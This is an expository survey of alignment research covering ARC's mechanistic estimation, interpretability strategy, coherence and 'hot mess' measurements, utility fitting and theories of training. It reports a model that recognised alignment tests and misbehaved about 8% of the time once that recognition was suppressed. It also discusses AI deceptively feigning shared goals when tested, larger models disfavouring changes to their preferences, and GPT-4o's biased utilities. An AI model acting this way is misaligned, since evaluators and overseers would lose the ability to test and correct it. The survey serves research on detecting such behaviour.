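ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does in the same time. The explanation can be at most a fixed multiple of the network's size. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not managed to define formally but which roughly means that it never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on 100 random inputs, a tester will guess that its average is close to 1. A mechanistic algorithm may raise its estimate only for those 100 inputs until it has an explanation that covers the others. This restriction is meant to catch models that behave well whenever they are tested.

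ARC does not require these explanations to be understandable to people, because it expects networks to contain structures far too complex for that. An explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. ARC is therefore betting on a general theory of how to analyse networks, while conceding that their contents are messy.

So far the method works on untrained networks. Take a neuron that adds 3 times one input to 4 times another and replaces any negative result with 0. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum has a variance of 3² + 4² = 25 and a standard deviation of 5. A textbook formula then gives the neuron's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 2, so there is no need to run the neuron on sample inputs. ARC's algorithm applies this kind of calculation layer by layer and also tracks correlations and more complicated statistics.

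Mechanistic estimation predicts what a network does by reasoning about it instead of testing it. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the best versions beat random testing on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They could also estimate, to within 30%, some probabilities 100 times smaller than testing could detect. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that, given a record of a network's training, such reasoning can estimate what the network does as well as any other method. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

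The method has worked less well on deeper networks. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on it, starting with 32-layer networks. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the basic version had about 40 times the squared error of plain random testing at this depth. The gain from the organisers' more elaborate version fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The best published entries relied mainly on better sampling, supplemented by structural analysis. However, the top-ranked contestants published nothing, so a better structural method may exist. A second round, with wider networks 16 layers deep, closed in October 2026.

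Trained networks are harder still, because training creates the correlations that the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) method ignores. *Low probability estimation* describes earlier tests on small transformers, in which methods that used the weights beat naive sampling but lost to smarter ways of searching for rare outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC's researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

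The same essay returns to the self-taught chess network, whose short description takes too long to run. ARC tentatively proposes a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last, so that an analyst can choose between brevity and speed. Cryptography poses another difficulty, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than running it. If training could produce such networks, no tool could explain them afterwards, so ARC plans to record each structure as it forms during training.

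*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that an explanation of limited size might leave out an AI's secret plans, since they might have no effect on its performance in training. If so, the explanation would need to include the plans while leaving out countless other things that don't affect performance either, and it is unclear what would make it do so.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally find. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it. He sees about a 10% chance of ARC achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives.

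### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Most interpretability researchers still want explanations that people can understand, but disagree about how complete these should be. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now picks tasks related to safety, tries the simplest methods first, and measures whether they help.

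The team made the change partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations, without knowing what level of accuracy would amount to understanding. It had also predicted that classifiers built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes, simple classifiers trained directly on a network's activations, as a "really boring technique" that works.

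The team's favourite success is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misbehaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. They didn't need to understand the rest of the network to do this. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concluded that simple steering like this had worked better than more complex methods.

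*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher at OpenAI, argues that the field should keep aiming to understand networks fully. A programmer can fix broken software by changing settings until it works, but won't know when it will break again. Future AI systems will probably differ a lot from present ones, and a fix that someone understands is more likely to keep working on them. The field can also measure its progress with its strictest tests of an explanation, on which every method currently scores zero.

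The essay's main evidence is OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which describes language models trained to have simpler, more traceable connections. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of an ordinary language model. In the new models, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI built these networks to be easy to interpret.

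A commenter replied that people probably can't fully understand AI systems, because the world is very detailed and the systems inherit much of that detail. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. The commenter had once hoped that decent heuristic arguments would be enough, but had become less optimistic because of phenomena such as self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one.

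Richard Ngo objected to the pragmatic approach on different grounds. He thinks that researchers who choose only projects with a foreseeable use will miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. One reply was that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticizes the approach. It argues that if researchers must beat methods that ignore a network's internals, the field will keep whatever performs best on the chosen task, whether or not it produces understanding.

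The pragmatists have methods that already help to test the most advanced models. The ambitious researchers have much better explanations, but of much smaller models, and nobody has yet combined the two.

### Is the mess in the networks or in the tools?

Neuroscientists' methods failed to reveal the simple design of a microprocessor, so interpretability tools might also make orderly networks look messy. The tools are certainly immature. If two autoencoders differ only in their starting values and one finds a feature that the other misses, that feature may reflect the tool as much as the network. In January 2026 researchers were still publishing networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters as unsolved puzzles, in a collection called AlgZoo, and size can't explain why networks that small remain unsolved.

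But better tools probably won't remove all the mess. The arithmetic heuristics passed a causal test, because switching them off damaged the sums they matched. Self-repair is also a property of the networks, and it would complicate any method that works by disabling parts. A language model also has to store an enormous number of unrelated facts, such as the capitals of countries, for which no short rule exists.

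The network that learned modular addition was trained under conditions unusually favourable to a clean mechanism. Its only task followed one exact rule, and the penalty on large weights removed whatever the task didn't require. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, and a rough rule that usually works may reduce its error almost as much as an exact one. If this explains the difference, we should expect clean mechanisms where a task has a short exact solution and training penalises longer ones, and heuristics in most other places. Researchers could test this by training small networks on modular addition mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary text, and checking whether the circles still form.

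## Measuring whether language models are coherent, 2023 to 2026

A network with messy internals could still behave as if it had one consistent goal, just as a gas obeys a simple law however its molecules move. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models behave this way, mostly by asking a model many related questions and comparing the answers.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Many arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous, including those from coherence theorems, assume that a very intelligent system will pursue its goals very consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this because humans seem to be the most intelligent animals but often undermine their own plans. His hot mess hypothesis is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

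As a first test, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed organisms, well-known people, institutions and AI models, 60 in all. Five then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the 14 knew the hypothesis. Within each group (living creatures, organisations and AI models), those ranked higher on intelligence tended to be ranked lower on coherence. The AI models also seemed much less coherent than animals of similar intelligence.

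The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. They had to judge both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and whether the entity is a "hot mess" that undermines itself. A large company has more aims than a thermostat, so a single utility function explains its behaviour less well, even if it pursues all its aims efficiently. Sohl-Dickstein, who called the survey a pilot, added that people may see incoherence in a clever creature's behaviour because they don't understand its plans.

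A less coherent agent can also be more effective if it is more capable. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By this measure, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it scores 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% scores 30. A commenter objected that the essay's argument works only if an agent must be more coherent than its victims to harm them. Humans have wiped out many species without any consistent plan to do so.

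### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. The group, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave AI models the same question at least 30 times and split their error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and approaches 1 if its failures are almost entirely inconsistent.

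Suppose a question has three options and A is correct. We can write each answer as three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option, so A is (1, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0). The error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and A. A model that answers A half the time and B half the time has an average answer of (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its bias² is therefore 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and its variance is also 0.5.

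| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.5 |

The best model in the table has the highest error-incoherence, well above the model that guesses at random. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, its error is 2(1 − *p*) and its bias² is 2(1 − *p*)². Variance is therefore a fraction *p* of the error, so the model's error-incoherence equals its accuracy.

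Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic version of the measure for most of their multiple-choice results, but the squared-error version showed similar patterns.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family in summer 2025. The models answered questions on graduate-level science, general knowledge and AI safety. They also fixed bugs in real software, and automated tests checked the fixes. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

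Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning, or the number of actions they took, on every type of task. Because models also reason longer about harder questions, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, but about as accurate. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

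Averaging several attempts helped more. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. But an agent can't average repeated attempts at actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Results for Google's Gemma 3 models were similar, but the larger of Meta's Llama 3 models were not more error-incoherent on the hardest questions.

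Another experiment tested whether networks learn what to aim for before they learn to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the target, and as network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective first and reliable pursuit of it later. However, each network always took the step it considered most likely, so the variance was across starting points, not repeated attempts. A small network that stops short of the target may also have learned the right goal but lack the ability to reach it.

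From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still worry about AI systems consistently pursuing a badly chosen goal that developers trained them on.

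### The dispute over the measure

Critics objected most to the conclusions about safety. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, yet it hardly ever fails, so the high score is no reason to think it would be bad at pursuing a harmful goal. A broken model that always gives the same answer, however, counts as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein said the measure describes what errors look like, not how common they are. He accepted the point about the broken model but thought the first model would be good to have, because its rare misbehaviour would not serve the same goal from one occasion to the next.

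This objection seems to matter more for some findings than for others. If a larger model raises its accuracy on a hard question from 20% to 60% and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.6 only because it has improved. This effect could explain part of the trend with size on the hardest questions. It can't easily explain the trend with reasoning length, because models made more errors on the questions they reasoned about for longest.

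That trend has another possible explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of a question's options, while a long one could make any of them look plausible. Answers that follow long reasoning would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

Another critic complained that the measure pools different kinds of failure. A coding agent may forget a warning it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for a warning it needed, or understand the danger and go ahead anyway. Only the last clearly concerns its values. The critic proposed repeating the warning just before the agent acts. If the agent then behaves well, it probably failed earlier because it had forgotten the warning.

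Variable behaviour can also serve a goal. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, and a writer who asks for ten story ideas wants them to differ. Hägele and colleagues avoided most such cases by using tasks with definite right answers, but this limits what they can infer about an AI with open-ended goals.

The most serious case is an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such an AI's errors would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about something people didn't want. This is true once it acts on its real goal, but if it behaves well whenever anyone tests it, the only errors in the data will be unintended mistakes, which may well be inconsistent.

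Critics also pointed out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that pursue difficult goals over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this effort reduces total error but does not particularly push the balance between bias and variance either way. He expects measured trends to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. But these trends come from models far from superintelligent, and one of the authors agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications. *The Hot Mess of AI* also renamed its measure, which an earlier abstract had called "incoherence". The old name invited readers to confuse the measure with having no consistent goals.

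### Fitting utilities to choices

A year earlier, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Utility Engineering*. They made 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In most experiments, they repeated each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

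They then looked for a utility function that explained the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies around an average μ with a variance of σ², so the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until these probabilities match the choices as closely as possible. Mazeika and colleagues tested the result on choices they had left out of the fitting.

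The fitted utilities predicted these choices better for larger models. For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes contained a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. In larger models, the value of a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. Simple classifiers could predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

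Some of the preferences were disturbing. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences had changed a lot.

Forced choices make it hard to tell a weak preference from none. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always picked option A, whichever that was. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000, and always took the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as indifference, and averaging over both orders made their utilities fit much better. But the model may instead have the kind of preferential gap that Thornley described, in which a small improvement to one option does not make the model prefer it. In both cases, averaging gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen. Researchers could distinguish the two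 by raising the $3,000 a few dollars at a time.

### Do the preferences survive a change of wording?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o and its smaller version gave similar answers when the question's language, punctuation, labels or phrasing changed, or when it appeared among software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated, but the models had to choose one of two outcomes every time.

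*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's preferences between people from different countries depended on whether it could decline to choose. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it picked the middle for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without a middle, it ranked people from some countries above people from others. Forced choices may reveal a bias that the five-point scale doesn't show, or they may create one. In either case, the utilities fitted to forced choices don't predict what GPT-4o will do when it can treat people equally.

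In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) changed the outcomes themselves, turning 100 of the original statements into ladders of seven versions, from least to most desirable. A ladder about religious freedom, for instance, might begin with a right to worship at home and end with full legal equality. They had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model with consistent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

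When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they preferred the better one 97% of the time. When they compared those versions with unrelated statements, they avoided any reversal in only 59.5% of cases on average. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Without extended reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25%, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. With reasoning, they scored 58%, 74% and 59%. These results count against the idea that consistent preferences emerge with scale, and they suggest that reasoning before answering matters more than size.

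The test is strict, since a single small dip among seven versions counts as a failure even if the curve rises overall, as most did. But a flat line passes. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, but its choices showed a statistically reliable response to the improvements in only 58% of cases, so some of its apparent consistency may come from not responding to them.

Other researchers have asked whether the preferences affect anything besides the choices used to measure them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese, each time promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the promise preferred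 the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could have done better. When told how much good work mattered, they produced the preferred version 77% of the time. The prize also had some effect, since work done for a plainly harmful cause won only 40% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. So some values influence what models produce, but the fitted rankings were a poor guide to which ones.

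Preferences inferred from more realistic decisions may be more useful. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that the preferences implied by models' choices between actions with uncertain results described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models with human survey data and finds that models' answers swing when researchers repeat a question, though advanced models have what it calls a "crystallized value core". Values that are steady in some contexts but not in others would fit shard theory better than a single utility function.

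### Long tasks

The clearest evidence against a simple hot mess picture comes from long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks and estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer (foxphilip, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*). The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human experts' time, at which that chance falls to 50%.

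In March 2025, METR reported that the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Most of the tasks behind that estimate took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that models improved so quickly that longer tasks became necessary. If a model's risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a one-hour horizon would mean a 50% chance of getting through each hour, and an eight-hour horizon would mean a chance of about 92%. A model that went off task at random every few minutes could not reach 92%.

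However, a time horizon doesn't measure whether a model's failures are consistent. A model with a 50% success rate could always complete half of the tasks and always fail the other half in the same way, which would give an error-incoherence of 0. It could also complete every task half the time, in which case its error-incoherence could be 0.5. Models can therefore work reliably for much longer than before while their remaining failures stay inconsistent.

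### Competence, preferences and goals

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "coherence" for three properties. The first is competence over long tasks, the ability to keep many steps directed at a result. The second is consistent preferences, meaning choices that fit together across questions and wordings. The third is a stable final goal, which an agent keeps pursuing for its own sake when its instructions, circumstances and available means change. A freelance programmer can have the first without the third, since she may spend a week on whatever one client wants and then work on something quite different for the next.

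| Work | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein | People's impressions of all three properties together |
| Hägele and colleagues | Whether repeated failures resemble one another |
| METR | Competence over long tasks |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Consistency of preferences, mostly in forced choices |
| *Randomness, Not Representation* | Whether preferences remain when a model can decline to choose |
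| Ajayi and colleagues | Consistency of preferences as outcomes improve |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Whether fitted preferences motivate better work |

None of these studies directly measures stable final goals. The nearest evidence is Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models tended to reject futures in which they had different preferences, but this too comes from forced choices between descriptions. To test for a final goal, researchers would have to give a model many long tasks with different instructions, block its usual route to the suspected goal, and see whether it kept finding new ones.

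An AI may not need a stable final goal to be dangerous. *The Hot Mess of AI* did not measure whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other, as one of its authors has acknowledged. An agent that adopted a different mistaken goal each time it started would have high error-incoherence, but it might still pursue each goal competently for a day.

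## Theories of training and theorems about capable agents, 2020 to 2026

Measurements of finished models don't predict well how the next one will turn out. A theory of training might do better, because it would calculate the result from a network's design, data and learning rule. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that such a theory is emerging, and named it learning mechanics. Just as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects through space, learning mechanics describes how the gradient moves a network's weights towards lower error.

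Theorists offer five kinds of evidence that a theory of training is possible. They can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks also become easier to describe as they grow very large, just as a gas is easier to describe when it has many molecules. Some measurements of networks follow simple empirical laws. Researchers can now calculate the right values of settings that engineers used to find by trial and error. Finally, networks with different designs and data often end up alike, which suggests a common explanation.

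### Networks that theorists can solve

The simplest solvable network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Suppose the correct output is *s* times the input, and both weights start out equal and small. If *a* is the product of the weights, then for suitable data and very small training steps

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

The product grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, and stops at *s*. If it starts at 0.01, the network takes 0.75 units of time to get halfway to a pattern of strength 4, and 2.3 units to get halfway to a pattern of strength 1. Larger networks of this kind learn many patterns at once and finish learning the strongest first. Ordinary networks don't follow this equation, but they also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

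Theorists have also studied what happens as the layers become infinitely wide. The outcome depends on how strongly the network scales its output. In one demonstration, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, its neurons clustered around the directions of the three they were imitating. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, though the error still fell. Theorists call the first case "rich" and the second "lazy". The theory of the lazy case is more complete, but a lazy network doesn't learn new features of its data, and learning such features is much of what makes deep learning powerful.

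### Scaling laws

The best-known empirical laws describe how a network's error on new data falls as engineers add weights, data or computing power. For weights, the law has the form

L(N) = A × N^(−α),

where N is the number of weights, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. It holds as long as neither data nor computing power is the bottleneck. For a language model, L is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.

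Suppose a model with 1 million weights has an error of 4.0 and one with 10 million has an error of 3.4. Each tenfold increase then multiplies the error by 0.85, so α is about 0.07. The law predicts an error of 2.9 for 100 million weights and 2.5 for a billion, so a developer can predict the error of an expensive model from a few cheap ones. From 1 million to 1 billion weights, the typical probability of the correct word rises from about 2% to about 9%. Halving the error takes about 18,000 times as many weights.

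Theorists do not know why the error follows a power law or what determines α. Some explanations point to the structure of the data, such as the number of independent ways it can vary, but the network's design and the training algorithm may also matter. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings before anyone has measured them. The power law is therefore still a fitted curve by the standard drawn from biology.

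Theorists understand another regularity better. If the error is ½*hw*² for a single weight *w*, a training step of size η changes *w* to (1 − η*h*)*w*. If η is 0.1 and the curvature *h* is 19, each step multiplies the weight by −0.9, so it bounces back and forth towards zero. If *h* is 21, each step multiplies it by −1.1, so the bounces grow. The boundary is 2/η, or 20. When researchers train a real network on all its data at every step, its sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays near there. Theorists have worked out that the bouncing pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which keeps training from diverging. Their equations closely match the path the weights take.

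### Tuning a large network on a small one

The most useful result so far concerns the learning rate (the step size η). A bad choice can ruin a training run, and trying many values on a very large network would be too expensive.

Suppose a neuron adds up signals of size 1 from the layer below, and one training step moves each of its weights by 0.001 in the helpful direction. With 100 inputs, the sum changes by 0.1. With 10,000 inputs it changes by 10, which could destroy whatever the network had learned. To keep the change at 0.1, the engineer must make the step 100 times smaller. In general, the engineer can write

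η = η₀ × width^*c*,

and the theory supplies *c*, which is −1 in this example and depends on the layer and the training algorithm. That leaves only η₀ to tune, and engineers can do this on a narrow, cheap network. In experiments with language models of different widths, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual method, but barely changed once researchers had corrected for width.

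The derivation assumes infinite width, and theorists are still working out why the method works at the widths people use. But it meets most of the criteria for a clean theory, because a few principles give a number that engineers can check and use.

### What learning mechanics leaves out

Simon and colleagues disagree with sceptics who say that decades of work should already have produced a theory if there was one. They reply that some of the phenomena a theory should explain appeared only with recent large networks, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They also respond to sceptics who say that the systems that theorists can solve are far too primitive. They accept that a theory of whole language models is a long way off, but point out that partial theories, such as the one for learning rates, already help with large models.

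These are good answers about training, but they don't help much with the questions that matter most for safety. Simon and colleagues say that functions with human meaning resist mathematical description, and invite the reader to write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels. They leave goals to a separate "psychology" of networks. Two language models could have the same average error even if only one deceives its users, and a scaling law could not distinguish them.

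Singular learning theory, which grew out of the work of the statistician Sumio Watanabe, is another route to a theory of training. It starts from the fact that many settings of the weights can give the same function: multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 1 and then by 6. A simple count of weights therefore overstates a network's complexity. Watanabe replaced the count with a number λ, which is small when a large region of settings works almost equally well. After *n* examples, a learner that follows the laws of probability favours the region with the lowest value of

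F = *n*L + λ ln *n*,

where L is the average error in that region. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and another has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 50. The learner prefers the simpler, less accurate solution until it has seen about 49,000 examples, and then switches. Researchers hope that such switches explain why networks sometimes acquire abilities suddenly. But the formula describes a learner that considers every possible setting at once, while real training follows a single path, so they have to check by experiment whether the switches correspond.

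### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

If every capable network ended up with the same internal concepts, what researchers learned about one would apply to the others, and perhaps to human concepts too. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. Their main evidence was that the better a language model is, the more closely its representations of captions resemble vision models' representations of the matching pictures.

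One measure of the resemblance uses 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for the captions in the language model and count how many of the ten match. For unrelated models, about 1% would match. Other measures compare the arrangement of all the items, including the distances between them.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some of these measures give large models higher similarity scores even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones have more layers to compare, which raises their scores because researchers usually report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above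 a threshold set by the shuffled data. For example, if a pair of models scores 0.30 and the threshold is 0.25, the excess is 0.05 out of a possible 0.75, which gives a corrected score of about 0.07.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With one common measure of overall arrangement, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them or in the overall arrangement.

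In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected to part of this conclusion. The measures of overall arrangement also depended on distances, so either the arrangement or the distances could have caused the drop. They instead joined all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two models shared. This count captures the arrangement of the whole collection but ignores the links' lengths. Agreement still rose with ability after the same correction. When they also required the lengths to match, the trend weakened for both neighbours and links.

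So there is good evidence that networks converge on which things belong together, but much less evidence that they converge on the exact distances between them. This is encouraging for people who hope to read a network's concepts, but the evidence comes from captioned pictures and videos. It doesn't establish that networks share people's concepts of harm or consent, and a network that did share them could still use them for other ends.

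### When two minds must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a shared concept is guaranteed. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables, or "latents". A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the latent is known, neither part of the world gives any further information about the other.
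- Redundancy: each part on its own is enough to determine the latent.

The temperature of a gas in a closed tank nearly satisfies both conditions. An observer can work it out from either half of the tank. Once the observer knows the temperature, the exact positions of molecules in the left half reveal almost nothing about those in the right half.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. This is roughly because everything the two halves have in common must pass through Bob's latent, and Alice's latent is something they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the full state of either half as his latent, so for the guarantee to hold, Alice's must be a function of each half on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

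The theorem also holds when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol tosses the coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this. She can almost always tell from the second batch which side won the majority in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

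Not every useful concept is natural in this sense. For example, if two thermometers have random errors, the true temperature explains why their readings agree, but neither reading determines it exactly. Alice and Bob must also agree about how to divide the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell expect that many minds will come to use natural latents, because these compactly summarize what one part of the world reveals about another, but they offer this as an intuition. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but somebody still has to find it. Fairness and consent matter more for alignment than temperature does, and we don't know whether either is even approximately a natural latent.

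### Agents that must contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that reliably achieves a wide range of goals that take many steps must have an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require such a model, because the world is its own best model.

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another never changes. The agent's choices are not random. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They assume nothing else about how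 the agent works or how it was trained.

From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate the probability P that an action leads to a particular state, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to offer the agent carefully chosen alternatives. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 35% of the time. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press button A and then have the door open at most *k* times in 20 pushes, or press button B and then have the door open more than *k* times in 20 pushes. The robot must choose a button before it pushes. When *k* = 6, the door has a 42% chance of opening at most 6 times, so a perfect robot presses B. When *k* = 7, the door has a 60% chance of opening at most 7 times, so the robot presses A. From the switch at 7 out of 20, the observer can infer that the robot acts on a probability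 of about 35%.

If P is 50%, δ is 10% and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points. With 10,001 steps, the limit falls to 0.7 points. But if P is only 1%, the limit at 101 steps is 1.5 points, so the agent might be treating the event as impossible. The developers of guaranteed safe AI need an accurate world model, and Richens and colleagues suggest extracting one from a capable agent. However, a safety proof depends heavily on rare events, for which the extracted model's relative error could be largest.

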